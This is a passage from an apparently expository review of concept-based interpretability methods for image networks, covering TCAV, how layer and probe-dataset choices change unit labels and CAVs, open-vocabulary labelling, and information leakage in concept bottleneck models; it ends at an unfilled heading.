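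The zebra experiment compared stripes with dots and zigzags using relative CAVs, so it shows that stripes mattered more than the other two patterns. In one GoogLeNet layer, "dotted" also scored high for zebras, but Kim and colleagues discarded that result because it failed their significance test. "Striped" scored highest in every layer that passed the test.

"Arms" scored higher than the other concepts for dumbbells, with only 30 pictures of each concept. This agreed with an earlier experiment in which researchers generated a picture to activate a network's dumbbell unit and got a dumbbell with an arm attached. The network had evidently learned from photographs of people lifting weights.

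Apart from a controlled experiment with captions, the main support for these findings is that they fit common sense or earlier work. That is reasonable evidence that TCAV can find a strong, expected influence, but it is less useful to someone who gets a surprising score and has to decide whether the network or the method is at fault.

Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs of the retina. The grades run from 0 (no disease) to 4 (the most advanced form). For grade 4, the signs that doctors use had high TCAV scores and an irrelevant sign had a low one. For grade 1, microaneurysms (tiny bulges in blood vessels) scored high, as doctors would expect, but so did a sign labelled "HMA", which is more typical of grade 2.

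The network often mistook grade 1 for grade 2, so the unexpected score may have revealed the cause of a real error. The doctor Kim and colleagues consulted said she would like to tell the network to give HMA less weight for grade 1, but they did not change the network to test whether this would correct the mistakes. HMA may also look enough like microaneurysms for the two CAVs to overlap. The high score could then partly reflect microaneurysms, which are a sign of grade 1.

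### The choice of layer

Classifier accuracy can help in choosing which layer to use. Kim and colleagues found that colours were easy to detect throughout a network, while accuracy for objects and people rose in the later layers. But two layers can both have high accuracy and still give different TCAV scores.

In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) studied this with Elements, a set of computer-generated pictures that each contain four coloured and patterned shapes. They trained a small network to recognise combinations such as "solid red squares" and tested the concept "cross". The score from the third layer they tested suggested that crosses counted in favour of "solid red squares", but the score from the next layer suggested that they counted against it. Classifiers detected shapes with more than 93% accuracy in both layers. The negative result is more plausible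 because a square cannot also be a cross, but an investigator studying photographs would seldom have such a clear check.

They found similar disagreements in networks trained on photographs. In ResNet-50, stripes appeared to raise the scores for tigers and leopards in the last layer they tested but not in earlier layers, although accuracy for stripes was above 96% in all of them. In a network they had trained to detect melanoma, a ruler in the picture appeared to count towards melanoma in one layer and against it in a later one. Accuracy for rulers differed by less than one percentage point between the two layers.

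Part of the explanation is mathematical. Nicolson and colleagues call two CAVs consistent if a step along one in the earlier layer always has the same effect as a step along the other in the later layer. If *f* stands for the calculations between the two layers, then for every picture:

f(a₁ + v₁) = a₂ + v₂

They prove that this requires *f* to be linear, possibly with a repeating pattern added. Ordinary networks do not have this form, because they contain operations such as the ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. Adding 2 to an activation of 1 raises the ReLU's output by 2. Adding 2 to −1 raises it by only 1, and adding 2 to −5 has no effect. No single amount added in the later layer can match all three changes.

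The CAVs are still related, however. Nicolson and colleagues found that the effects of two "striped" CAVs differed less than those of two CAVs made from random images. A computer search for the best possible match reduced the difference further but could not eliminate it. They also generated pictures that strongly activated the "car" CAV in successive layers. The pictures for earlier layers contained boxy shapes, and those for later layers contained recognisable sections of cars. "Car" in one layer is therefore a somewhat different concept from "car" in another, and the scores for both layers can be correct.

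To find out how common disagreement is, they calculated a consistency score for each pair of a concept and a class. They looked at whether the TCAV score in each layer was above or below the average for CAVs made from random images, which is usually close to 0.5:

consistency = |2 × (share of layers above that average) − 1|

The result is 1 if all layers are on the same side and 0 if they split evenly. If six of eight layers agree, it is 0.5.

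| | Elements | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of concept and class | 690 | 96 |
| Average consistency | 0.841 | 0.868 |
| Pairs with consistency 0 | 5.5% | 2.1% |
| Pairs with consistency 0.5 or less | 23% | 14% |

On average, about 92% of the layers for Elements and 93% for ResNet-50 agreed with the majority. *ICON decomposition* describes adjacent layers as often inconsistent, which seems a little strong given these figures. Even so, in nearly one in four pairs for Elements and roughly one in seven for ResNet-50, at least a quarter of the layers contradicted the rest. Someone who tests only one layer can't tell whether a pair is one of these, so Nicolson and colleagues recommend testing several.

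They also advise against using a layer that has only linear steps after it, as the last convolutional layer often does. The gradient there is the same for every picture, so every picture gives the same derivative and a single CAV can only score 0 or 1. A score of 1.0 for stripes in such a layer would look like separate evidence from each zebra picture, but it would reflect only that one shared value.

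In *GCAV*, He, Sinha and colleagues (2025) try to remove the need to choose a layer. They report that some layers give high zebra scores even to "dotted" and "zigzagged". They combine the CAVs from many layers into one, then translate it back into a direction for each layer. The resulting scores vary less from layer to layer, but they train the combined CAV partly by penalising this variation, so we would expect the scores to agree more whether or not they had become more accurate. If layers represent different aspects of a concept, some of the disagreement that the method removes may have been informative.

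## Changing the probe dataset while the model stays the same

An investigator who has chosen a layer and a method still has to choose the images. To see how much this choice matters, Ramaswamy and colleagues explained one network twice, using a different image collection each time.

The network was a ResNet-18, a smaller version of ResNet-50, trained on Places365, which contains photographs of 365 kinds of scene. The two probe datasets, both parts of Broden, were ADE20k (19,733 pictures) and Pascal (10,103). Ramaswamy and colleagues used 60% of each dataset to produce the explanations, 20% to choose settings and 20% for testing. They then compared the two datasets' unit labels, CAVs and explanations of whole classes.

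### Two explanations of a corn field

Each class explanation was a weighted list of objects, like the one for "bedroom" with its 37 weights. Ramaswamy and colleagues list the concepts with the largest weights for ten randomly chosen scenes, five of which are shown below.

| Scene | Top concepts with ADE20k | Top concepts with Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| Hockey arena | grandstand, goal, ice rink, scoreboard | plaything, road |
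| Corn field | field, plant, sky, streetlight | tire, sky, dog, water, signboard |
| Bedroom | bed, cup, tapestry, lamp, blind | bed, frame, wood, sofa, bedclothes |
| Legislative chamber | seat, chair, pedestal, flag, witness stand | microphone, book, paper |
| Tree farm | tree, hedge, land, path, pole | tree, tent, sheep, mountain, rock |

The two lists share one word in eight of the ten scenes and none in the other two. Some of the difference is only wording. The lists for "hardware store" share "box", but one also has "shelf" and the other has "shelves".

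A larger part probably comes from *base rates*, the share of a collection's pictures that contain a concept. Dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal's pictures (about 1,200) and 0.5% of ADE20k's (about 100). Suppose the network labels 20 Pascal pictures "corn field" and five of them show a dog. That 25% is about twice the rate in the whole collection, so "dog" may get a positive weight even if dogs don't affect the network's output. ADE20k may have no pictures of a dog in a corn field, and the penalty on weak weights would then leave "dog" off the list.

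The datasets also frame their scenes differently. Ramaswamy and colleagues found close-ups of sleepers in Pascal's bedroom images, and people in its tree farm images but not in ADE20k's. A photo of a farm taken for its people or sheep will include different things from one taken for its trees, and the fit can only use what is in the pictures.

Each list may still describe its own collection fairly, since it names the objects that distinguish the pictures the network called "corn field" from the other pictures in that collection. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that such explanations apply only to images from the same distribution as the probe dataset, meaning images with a similar mix of contents and styles. This seems right for the class lists.

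### Units with two names

In network dissection, 123 of the 512 units in the layer before the output reached the 0.04 cut-off with both datasets. Network dissection labelled one of these, unit 239, a "pool table" detector with ADE20k and a "horse" detector with Pascal.

Ramaswamy and colleagues count 60 of the 123 units as having very different labels in the main text, but 69 in the appendix, which lists them all. The difference may come from judgement, since they give no rule for "very different". They treat "runway" and "airplane" as similar but "car" and "bus" as very different. On either count, the choice of dataset changed about half of the labels. The comparison leaves out units that reached the cut-off with only one dataset and therefore had no label with the other.

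The two datasets have different concept labels. Of the 123 units, 11 are "bus" detectors with Pascal, but only two are "autobus" detectors with ADE20k, which uses that word for a bus. Seven are "pool table" detectors with ADE20k and none are with Pascal. Bau and colleagues merged synonyms when they built Broden, but this comparison appears to use the original labels.

The frequency of each concept in the images also affects a unit's label, because the activation threshold depends on the images. Suppose a unit outputs 10 on horses' legs, 6 on chairs' legs and 1 everywhere else, and the threshold selects the top 5,000 of a collection's million map locations. If 6,000 locations show horses' legs and 6,000 show chairs' legs, all 5,000 will be on horses. If a second collection has as many locations showing chairs' legs but only 200 showing horses' legs, the remaining 4,800 will be on chairs. The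 unit would probably be labelled "horse" using the first collection and "chair" using the second, even though its response to any given picture is the same.

Such a unit responds to two things. Ramaswamy and colleagues looked up both labels of each of the 69 units in both datasets to check whether units like this could explain their result. The table gives their figures for five units.

| Unit | Label with ADE20k (IoU) | Pascal's label in ADE20k | Label with Pascal (IoU) | ADE20k's label in Pascal |
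|---|---|---|---|---|
| 185 | chair (0.077) | 0.014 | horse (0.153) | 0.011 |
| 239 | pool table (0.069) | 0.011 | horse (0.171) | 0.000 |
| 257 | tent (0.042) | 0.000 | bus (0.279) | 0.005 |
| 383 | bed (0.069) | 0.064 | curtain (0.079) | 0.010 |
| 446 | pool table (0.193) | 0.000 | TV monitor (0.086) | 0.006 |

Only seven of the 69 units, including unit 383, had both labels score above 0.04 in the same dataset. Ramaswamy and colleagues concluded that units with several meanings were not the reason for the different labels.

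But the check can work only if a dataset has both labels and enough examples of each. For 56 of the 69 units, at least one of the two looked-up scores is zero to three decimal places, and for 18 of them both are. "Bus" scores zero in ADE20k for all nine units where it was looked up, as it must if ADE20k labels buses "autobus". With Pascal, unit 257 is labelled "bus" and has the highest IoU of all 123 units. With ADE20k, it is labelled "tent" with an IoU of 0.042, so its IoU for "autobus" there cannot be higher than that. But a low IoU for "autobus" would not show that the unit ignores buses, because a concept that covers very little of a dataset cannot reach a high IoU.

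Unit 185's IoU for "chair" falls from 0.077 on ADE20k to 0.011 on Pascal. Missing labels do not explain the drop, since chairs appear in 16.7% of ADE20k's pictures and 13.5% of Pascal's, but the threshold could. If the unit responds to both chairs and horses but more strongly to horses, Pascal's many horses would fill the top 0.5% of activations and the chairs would fall below the threshold. The check would then miss the kind of unit it was meant to find. A better check would merge the two datasets and their vocabularies and compare the unit's average activation on chairs, horses and everything else, without a threshold.

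### How different the directions are

For TCAV, Ramaswamy and colleagues chose 32 concepts that appear in at least 1% of the pictures, such as "ceiling" and "rock". For each concept, they trained one linear classifier on each dataset, using the 512 activations of the layer before the output, which gave two CAVs per concept. The classifiers worked well, with an average AUC of 92.0% for ADE20k and 88.1% for Pascal. AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random picture with the concept above a random one without it.

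Yet the two CAVs for each concept had low cosine similarity, ranging from −0.024 for "rock" to 0.267 for "ceiling". The average is given as 0.078 in the text and 0.087 in the table. The 32 values in the appendix have a mean of 0.0875, equivalent to an angle of 85 degrees, and a median of 0.078, so the figure in the text is probably the median.

That is small, but larger than chance would produce. Two random directions in 512 dimensions have a cosine that is typically about 0.04 in size:

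typical size of the cosine = 1 / √512 ≈ 0.044

Of the 32 cosines, 14 are more than twice this value, where we would expect fewer than one by chance, and 29 are positive, where we would expect 16. The two CAVs for a concept therefore usually share something. It is harder to tell how much, because a network's activations do not spread evenly over all 512 dimensions, and CAVs for unrelated concepts may also be more alike than random directions. Comparing CAVs for unrelated concepts, such as "ceiling" from ADE20k and "rock" from Pascal, would show how alike they are, but Ramaswamy and colleagues do not report such a comparison.

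They also do not report how similar two CAVs for a concept are when both come from the same dataset. Without this split-half baseline, we cannot separate the effect of changing the dataset from ordinary sampling noise. If the errors in the two CAVs are independent, then roughly:

measured cosine ≈ noise-free cosine × √(r₁ × r₂)

Here r₁ is the cosine between CAVs from two separate samples of ADE20k, each as large as the original, and r₂ is the same for Pascal. If both are 0.8, a measured cosine of 0.0875 implies a noise-free cosine of about 0.11, so nearly all the disagreement comes from the datasets. If both are 0.3, the noise-free cosine is about 0.29. More images would reduce the noise but not the difference between the datasets. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* reports that a CAV's variance falls roughly as 1/N, where N is the number of random examples.

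Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the datasets' different distributions caused the low cosines. They give the base rates of dogs and chairs as examples, but these offer little support, because "dog" is not among the 32 concepts and "chair" has a cosine of only 0.034 despite similar base rates in both datasets. The things that appear with a concept may matter more, since a CAV can also capture them, such as desks around the chairs in one dataset and people sitting on them in the other.

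We also can't tell from a low cosine between CAVs how often an investigator would reach a different conclusion, because Ramaswamy and colleagues compared the vectors and not the TCAV scores. Only a linear step follows the layer they used, so by Nicolson and colleagues' argument each CAV can only score 0 or 1 for a class, and the two CAVs for a concept would give either the same score or opposite scores. If the direction that raises a class's score were random, two CAVs with a cosine of 0.0875 would agree 53% of the time, which is close to chance. But the direction is not random for a class that depends on the concept, so both "ceiling" CAVs might well give the same score for an indoor scene.

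### Later comparisons

In *Estimation of Concept Explanations Should be Uncertainty-Aware*, Piratla, Heo and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison with importance scores. They explained 50 scenes with about 730 concepts, again using a ResNet-18 trained on Places365 and the same two datasets. Because methods produce different kinds of score, they ranked the concepts and divided each rank by the number of concepts. They averaged the gap between each concept's two ranks, counting only concepts with some importance.

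The average gap was 0.41 for a fit to people's object labels, similar to the gap for the class lists above. On average, two random ranks differ by 0.33 and the top rank differs from a random one by 0.5, so this gap suggests the two lists had little in common.

TCAV's gap was also 0.41, but this figure is hard to interpret. Piratla and colleagues used the last layer before the output, where a single CAV can only score 0 or 1, and they ranked tied concepts alphabetically. If they computed only one CAV per concept, much of the ranking was just alphabetical order.

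Their own method had a gap of 0.19. It uses CLIP, a model trained on captioned pictures, to recognise concepts from their names, and it reduces the importance of any concept it cannot estimate reliably. A concept that is rare or missing in the probe dataset therefore gets an importance near zero. This is better than giving it a large, accidental weight, but a reader who sees only the score can't tell whether the concept is unimportant or the dataset had too few examples to test it.

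In *Knowledge Graphs for Empirical Concept Retrieval*, Tětková, Scheidt and colleagues (2024) tested two newer image models, ViT and data2vec. Both are transformers, which divide a picture into patches instead of sliding filters across it. The team made CAVs for bicycles, bottles, cats, potted plants and sheep, once with pictures from Wikimedia Commons and once with pictures from Pascal.

The cosine similarity between the two CAVs for a concept was 0.15 to 0.35 in models with only general pretraining, and 0.2 to 0.5 in models further trained on a classification task. Tětková and colleagues report similarities of 0.7 to 0.85 when they changed only the counterexamples. For three other concepts, the averages over all layers of the image models were a little lower, from 0.62 to 0.75.

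This is the best evidence that the dataset effect is more than sampling noise and is not limited to older networks. The effect is weaker than the one Ramaswamy and colleagues found, although the models, layers and image collections all differ. The comparison with new counterexamples probably exaggerates the contrast somewhat, because the concept images stayed the same. Two new sets of cat pictures from Wikimedia would have been a fairer baseline.

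Tětková and colleagues also used the Wikimedia classifiers to recognise concepts in Pascal pictures. In the later layers, accuracy was 65–85% for the pretrained models and 73–97% for the further-trained ones, compared with 80–90% on Wikimedia pictures. A classifier can thus recognise cats in a new dataset even when its direction is quite different from the one that training on that dataset would have produced. This is possible because many directions give cats a higher score than other things. TCAV depends on the direction itself, so good accuracy on a second dataset does not mean that the TCAV score would stay the same.

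Neither study compared unit labels. In *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025) examined how much those labels depend on which pictures are in a single probe dataset. They drew 100 random resamples of the dataset and labelled units of a ResNet-50 with each one. Network dissection gave more stable labels than CLIP-Dissect, which uses CLIP instead of human-drawn outlines.

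They also derive a limit on the sampling error. For a version of IoU that counts whole pictures instead of pixels, the error is at most the following with probability 1 − δ:

error ≤ √( ln(2/δ) / 2n )

Here *n* is the number of pictures in which the unit is active, the concept is present, or both. With 1,000 pictures and 95% confidence, the limit is 0.043, slightly more than network dissection's cut-off. With 10,000 pictures, it is 0.014. A dataset with few examples of a concept can therefore give an unreliable score even if its pictures are typical.

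The formula assumes that the pictures are independent samples from one distribution. It estimates how far a score from ADE20k might be from the score with unlimited pictures of the same kind, but it doesn't predict the score from Pascal. An investigator could resample ADE20k a hundred times, get "pool table" for unit 239 every time, and still get "horse" from Pascal.

### Stripes on the left

Two probe datasets can contain the same concept equally often but show it in different parts of the image. In a convolutional layer, a CAV has a separate weight for each unit at each location. Nicolson and colleagues tested whether a CAV can represent a concept in only one part of the image.

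They used their Elements pictures and made one set of concept images with stripes only on the left and another with stripes only on the right. To see which parts of the picture a CAV depended on, they computed the length of its weights at each location:

spatial norm at a location = √(sum of the squared weights of all units there)

When the stripes could appear anywhere, the norms, averaged over several CAVs, were about equal across the picture. When the stripes were always on the left, the norms were high on the left and close to zero on the right, so activations on the right had almost no effect on the TCAV score. Nicolson and colleagues found the same effect with photographs when they greyed out parts of the concept images, leaving stripes only at the edges or only in the middle.

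They then trained a network to recognise classes such as "striped triangles on the left". For that class, the CAVs for "striped" and "striped on the left" both had high TCAV scores, but the scores for "striped on the right" often did not differ significantly from those of random CAVs. An investigator whose striped pictures all had stripes on the right might conclude that stripes did not matter for this class. Photographers tend to put their subject in the middle, so a CAV made from ordinary photographs may partly represent "striped in the middle".

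A concept's position in the picture is unlikely to explain the low cosines that Ramaswamy and colleagues found, because a ResNet-18 averages each unit's activations over the whole picture before the layer they used. Position could matter in earlier layers, where most TCAV experiments are done. Nicolson and colleagues also found preliminary signs of spatially dependent CAVs in transformers, though spatial norms cannot reveal them there. They suggest creating such CAVs deliberately to test whether a network treats a concept differently in different parts of the picture.

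### Matching the training data

Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a probe dataset with a distribution similar to that of the network's training data. To measure how well a dataset meets this condition, they reset the network's last layer, leave the rest unchanged, and retrain that layer on the probe dataset to reproduce the network's original answers. The original weights would reproduce every answer, so low accuracy means the probe images did not contain enough information to recover those weights.

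The retrained layer reproduced 63.7% of the scene classifier's answers with Pascal as the probe dataset and 75.7% with ADE20k. For a bird classifier, tested on pictures from the same collection as its training pictures, the figure was 89.3%. Ramaswamy and colleagues call these figures strict upper bounds on how much of a model an explanation can cover, because concept labels contain less information than the network's own activations.

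"Strict" is a little too strong, because a fit with a few dozen concepts has far fewer weights to learn than one with a layer's 512 inputs, so it may need fewer pictures. Dataset size also affects the figures. If 60% of each dataset was used for training, Pascal provided about 17 pictures per scene and ADE20k about 32, which could account for some of the gap between 63.7% and 75.7%. Drawing equally large samples from both would show whether it does. The bird result comes from a different network with 200 classes, so it is only a rough guide to what a well-matched dataset can achieve. Still, the test takes little computation, and a result like 63.7% is a good reason to distrust an explanation of the whole network.

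This advice is hard to follow because few image datasets have concept labels, and Ramaswamy and colleagues call for more of these datasets. They warn that labelling some of the training images instead may lead to overfitting. A network can respond differently to images it has memorised than to new ones.

A probe dataset that matches the training data also shares its accidental correlations. In Goyal and colleagues' experiment with coloured bars, matched probe images would make "red" look like a good explanation for "horizontal", even for a network that ignored colour. To separate colour from orientation, an investigator needs images that the training data mostly lacks, such as green horizontal bars.

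What the probe images should resemble also depends on the question. It makes sense to use images similar to the training data when describing what a network does on familiar pictures. But if a network trained on tidy, well-lit bedrooms fails on photographs from people's phones, the investigator needs probe images that resemble the phone pictures.

Using two datasets can help show which findings depend on the images. "Bed" is on both lists for bedrooms and "tree" is on both lists for tree farms, so these concepts deserve more trust than "tapestry" or "tent". A concept on only one list needs a further check, starting with whether the other dataset has a label for it and how many pictures carry that label.

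## The concept set: what an explanation can and cannot say

Even with well-chosen images, network dissection labels a unit with the best match on the investigator's list of concepts. If the list doesn't include the property that the unit detects, the label may instead name something that often contains that property.

### When the right word is missing

In one example from Bau and colleagues, people described a unit labelled "crosswalk" as "horizontal lines". To illustrate how this can happen with invented numbers, suppose the unit is active on 1,000 pixels, all showing horizontal lines. Of these, 150 lie on crosswalks, 200 on window blinds and 200 on stairs.

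| Concept | Pixels it covers | Pixels shared with the unit | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crosswalk | 500 | 150 | 0.11 |
| Blind | 5,000 | 200 | 0.03 |
| Stairs | 8,000 | 200 | 0.02 |
| Horizontal lines (not on the list) | 2,000 | 1,000 | 0.50 |

"Crosswalk" scores highest because crosswalks cover a small area, although 85% of the unit's active pixels lie elsewhere. Without "crosswalk" on the list, no concept would reach the 0.04 cut-off, and the unit would no longer count as a detector.

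The label has some basis, since crosswalks do activate the unit. But someone who trusts the label would expect the unit to be inactive indoors, and would have no reason to suspect the blinds if the network mistook an office for a street.

TCAV can lead to the same substitution, even though it does not choose from a list. If a class depends on horizontal lines and the investigator tests only "crosswalk", the crosswalk score will probably be high.

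### More candidates, more accidental matches

The obvious remedy is a longer list, but with more candidates it becomes more likely that one of them matches by accident. Suppose each unrelated concept has a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing the cut-off for a given unit. If the list has *C* such concepts and they are independent, then:

chance of at least one accidental match = 1 − (1 − 0.001)^C

| Concepts on the list | Chance of at least one accidental match | Chance per concept that would keep the total at 5% |
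|---|---|---|
| 32 | 3% | 1 in 620 |
| 1,197 | 70% | 1 in 23,000 |
| 20,000 | almost 100% | 1 in 390,000 |

Real concepts are not independent. "Bus" and "van" will often pass or fail together, so the true chances of an accidental match would be lower. But a layer may have 512 units, each with its own chance of such a match. The rotation test, which compared units with random mixtures of units, is a useful check on this risk for a whole layer.

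*In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026) includes the length of the list in a significance test. The test measures how surprising each of a unit's matches is compared with other units' matches, then calculates the share *s* of the total surprise that belongs to one concept. If there were no real associations, the chance that a given concept had at least that share would be:

(1 − s)^(C − 1)

With 100 concepts, the chance that a concept the investigator chose in advance has a share of at least 5% is 0.6%. Under the same assumptions, the chance that at least one of the 100 concepts has such a share is about 49%. An investigator who looks at all 100 and reports the one with the largest share needs to use the 49% figure, so a 5% share is much weaker evidence in that case.

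A longer list can also give worse explanations if its words are less suitable. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) tested how well explanations predicted the activations of units in a late layer of ResNet-50. The average correlation was 0.338 with 1,000 ImageNet class names, 0.356 with 20,000 common English words, and 0.377 with 8,438 concepts that combined class names, Broden labels and common nouns. The 20,000 words probably did worse than the 8,438 concepts because they lacked some of the precise class names.

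### Red triangles

Even when a concept is on the list and easy to detect, its score can reflect a different concept. Nicolson and colleagues call two concepts entangled if the CAV for one also responds to the other. To study this, they trained networks on three versions of their Elements pictures. In the first version, every combination of colour, shape and texture was equally likely. In the second, only triangles could be red, but they could also be green or blue. In the third, all triangles were red and nothing else was.

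They then calculated TCAV scores for the class "striped triangles", which depends only on texture and shape. In the first version, only "striped" and "triangle" had high scores across several layers. In the second, "red" had high scores too. But the network correctly classified all 2,374 test images that contained a striped triangle, so Nicolson and colleagues think the network is unlikely to have relied on red.

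Even a small overlap between two CAVs can produce a high score, because TCAV counts only the sign of each derivative. Suppose the "red" CAV has a cosine similarity of 0.3 with the "triangle" CAV, and the class score depends only on the triangle direction, rising by 2 per unit. The derivative along "red" is then 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 for every picture, so the TCAV score is 1.0.

The lack of errors shows that the network could recognise striped triangles that were not red. It doesn't quite show that red had no influence. Every red shape in this version was a triangle, so red was good evidence for a triangle. A striped red square would be a better test.

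Adding a related concept to the list can expose the problem. An investigator who tested only red, green and blue would see a high score for red and might conclude that colour mattered. If she also tested "triangle", she could compare its CAV with the one for "red". Nicolson and colleagues found no positive association between the two in the first version and a small one in the second. In the third, the two CAVs were almost as similar as two CAVs for the same concept. An unexpected similarity suggests that the scores may not be separate findings.

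In the numerical example, she could also subtract the part of the "red" CAV that lies along "triangle", which would reduce the derivative to zero. This would not help in the third version, because the training images gave the network no reason to distinguish red things from triangles. She also has to think of triangles in the first place, which is easy with four shapes and much harder with photographs.

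### Combining labels

Combining existing labels can extend a concept list without labelling more images. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) joined Broden labels with AND, OR and NOT, so that "(water OR river) AND NOT blue" describes water that is not blue. Mu and Andreas applied this method to the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on scenes, using 1,105 concepts.

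There are about 2.4 million two-concept formulas alone, so their program does not try every combination. It extends the ten best formulas by one concept, keeps the ten best results, and repeats until the formulas contain ten concepts. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) points out that this shortcut can miss the best formula. Trying every formula would take about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ operations.

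The average IoU rose from 0.059 with single labels to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts. Network dissection had labelled one unit "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. The ten-concept formula for that unit had an IoU of 0.17 and included pitches, baseball fields, tennis courts and volleyball courts, so the unit seems to detect sports grounds in general. Mu and Andreas inspected 128 units and judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination of concepts and that 31% responded to at least some unrelated things.

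Some of the increase in IoU is automatic, because the best formula with up to ten concepts cannot have a lower IoU than the best single concept. With so many candidates, some formulas will also fit chance patterns in the image collection. Scoring the formulas on new images would show how much of the increase generalizes.

Combining labels also cannot name a concept that the label set lacks. One unit's formula was "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". Mu and Andreas realised that the unit detected vertical rails, which have no label in Broden. The formula was a useful clue, but a person had to look at the pictures to work out what the three things had in common. Of the 88 units Mu and Andreas judged meaningful, 28 had formulas whose words were not obviously related.

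### Open vocabularies

*CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) replaces human labels on the probe images with CLIP, a model trained on captioned pictures that can score how well any phrase fits any picture. The method records a unit's average activation on each probe image, uses CLIP to score every image against every word on a list, and chooses the word whose scores best fit the images that activate the unit. The list is usually 20,000 common English words.

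They tested the method on the output units of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, where each unit's correct label is the name of its class. The table shows how often the method found the exact name when the concept set was the 1,000 class names.

| Probe images | Units with the correct name |
|---|---|
| ImageNet validation images | 95.0% |
| Broden | 70.5% |
| CIFAR-100 (small pictures in 100 categories) | 46.2% |

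The network, the word list and the method were the same in each row, so the whole difference comes from the images. The word list also mattered. With ImageNet images, the average similarity between the label and the class name was 0.42 for Broden's labels, 0.53 for the 20,000 words and 0.97 for the class names themselves, where 1 means identical in meaning.

The 46.2% is still impressive, because CIFAR-100 contains no pictures of dogs or birds. The method found the right breed for 46 of 118 dog units and the right species for 22 of 59 bird units. It identified two kinds of heron from pictures of dolphins and dinosaurs, presumably because CLIP and the classifier both gave these pictures slightly raised scores for heron. Network dissection cannot do this, since a concept that is absent from the images has an IoU of zero. But an investigator who saw only dolphins and dinosaurs could not check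 the label "heron".

A unit inside a network has no class name to compare its label with. *CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) therefore gives each label to an image generator and runs the resulting pictures through the network. Its main score is the probability that the unit is more active for a random generated picture than for a random ordinary photograph, so 0.5 means the label is no better than a guess.

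Three methods were tested on the second-to-last layer of six networks. CLIP-Dissect averaged 0.78 to 0.95, depending on the network. INVERT, which chooses from a dataset's existing labels, averaged 0.73 to 0.96, but it has an advantage because it chooses them by the same kind of score that the test uses. MILAN, which writes its own descriptions instead of choosing from a list, averaged only 0.44 to 0.65. The test may be a little unfair to MILAN because some of its descriptions, such as "white areas", are hard for an image generator to draw. In an experiment on one network, all the methods generally did worse in earlier layers.

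A high CoSy score is good evidence that a unit's label is not random, but it probably cannot rule out that the unit responds to a proxy for the labelled concept. Generated pictures of crosswalks would contain horizontal lines, so they would activate the "crosswalk" unit more than most photographs do. *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (2026) shows a similar problem with real pictures. It confirmed a unit's label if at least 80% of newly retrieved pictures of the concept activated the unit, and 32 of 64 units passed. One of them, labelled "snowy mountain", was active for 95% of the snowy mountain pictures but also for 53% of the other pictures.

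An open vocabulary removes the need for labelled images, but the investigator still chooses the words, the probe images and the model that connects them. The choice of model can matter more than the choice of words. When *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* replaced its image-text model, SigLIP, with CLIP, the average correlation fell from 0.377 to 0.324, a larger drop than from switching to either of the other word lists. Oikarinen and Weng warn that their method may fail on specialised subjects that CLIP knows little about, such as astronomy. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) combines open vocabularies with logical formulas, but still needs a probe dataset.

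### Roman law and random strings

Some researchers build the concept list into the network itself. A *concept bottleneck model* first scores a picture on each concept, then computes its answer from those scores alone, which should in principle make its explanations reliable. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, using concept lists unrelated to the pictures.

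Tapli and colleagues used two concept lists, one of words from the Wikipedia page on Roman law and the other of 2,500 random strings of letters. They had an image-text model score each picture against each entry, then trained the concept layer to reproduce those scores. A final layer sorted the pictures into 100 ImageNet categories. Accuracy was above 85% with either list.

This is possible because both layers are linear. If *f(x)* is the list of numbers that an image network produces for a picture, W₁ is the concept layer and W₂ is the final layer, then:

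answer = W₂(W₁ f(x)) = (W₂W₁) f(x)

The two layers together are equivalent to a single linear classifier on *f(x)*. The choice of concepts between them hardly matters as long as the concept scores preserve the information needed for classification. Thousands of scores can preserve it even if each is a meaningless mixture of the numbers in *f(x)*.

A plausible list of concepts is more likely to mislead than a list of Roman law terms, because people may take the model's high accuracy as evidence that it uses the concepts as named. Nobody would believe that a network recognises an animal by its resemblance to "jurisprudentes".

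Tapli and colleagues propose putting a ReLU inside the concept layer so that the two layers no longer reduce to one. With relevant concepts suggested by GPT-3, this lowered accuracy from 88.0% to 82.3%. Training the model to imitate an ordinary linear classifier raised it to about 85.5%. With the same training but random strings as concepts, accuracy was about 60%, roughly 25 points lower.

The list therefore matters more after the change, but random strings still transmit a lot of information, since guessing would give 1%. Tapli and colleagues say that the ReLU forces predictions to "genuinely pass through the concept space", which seems too strong given this result. They acknowledge that their final models need more testing for such leakage.

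Tapli and colleagues also propose checking a concept list before training by measuring the entropy of a picture's concept scores, which is low when a few concepts stand out. With the image-text model SAIL, the entropy for the ImageNet pictures was 3.66 for relevant concepts, 4.50 for Roman law and 4.57 for random strings. With CLIP, it was nearly identical for relevant concepts (4.479) and Roman law (4.480). For a collection of bird photographs, entropy with CLIP was slightly lower for Roman law than for the birds' actual attributes. The CLIP figures therefore do not support their claim that the separation is clear across all the models they tried.

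*Concept Flow Models* (2026) arranges the concepts in a hierarchy, which limited accuracy with random concepts to 75% on CIFAR-10, a set of pictures in ten categories. This is still far above the 10% expected from guessing. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses a stricter test, which shuffles the concept labels among the training images and retrains the model. The shuffled labels no longer match the pictures, so accuracy should fall to chance. The paper reports no sign of leakage in its model.

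Leaving a concept off the list can make leakage worse. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) measured how well each concept's score predicted the other concepts. The scores predicted a concept missing from the list with an AUC of about 0.75, where 0.5 is chance, so the model had encoded information about the missing concept in the scores for other concepts.

### How many concepts people can use

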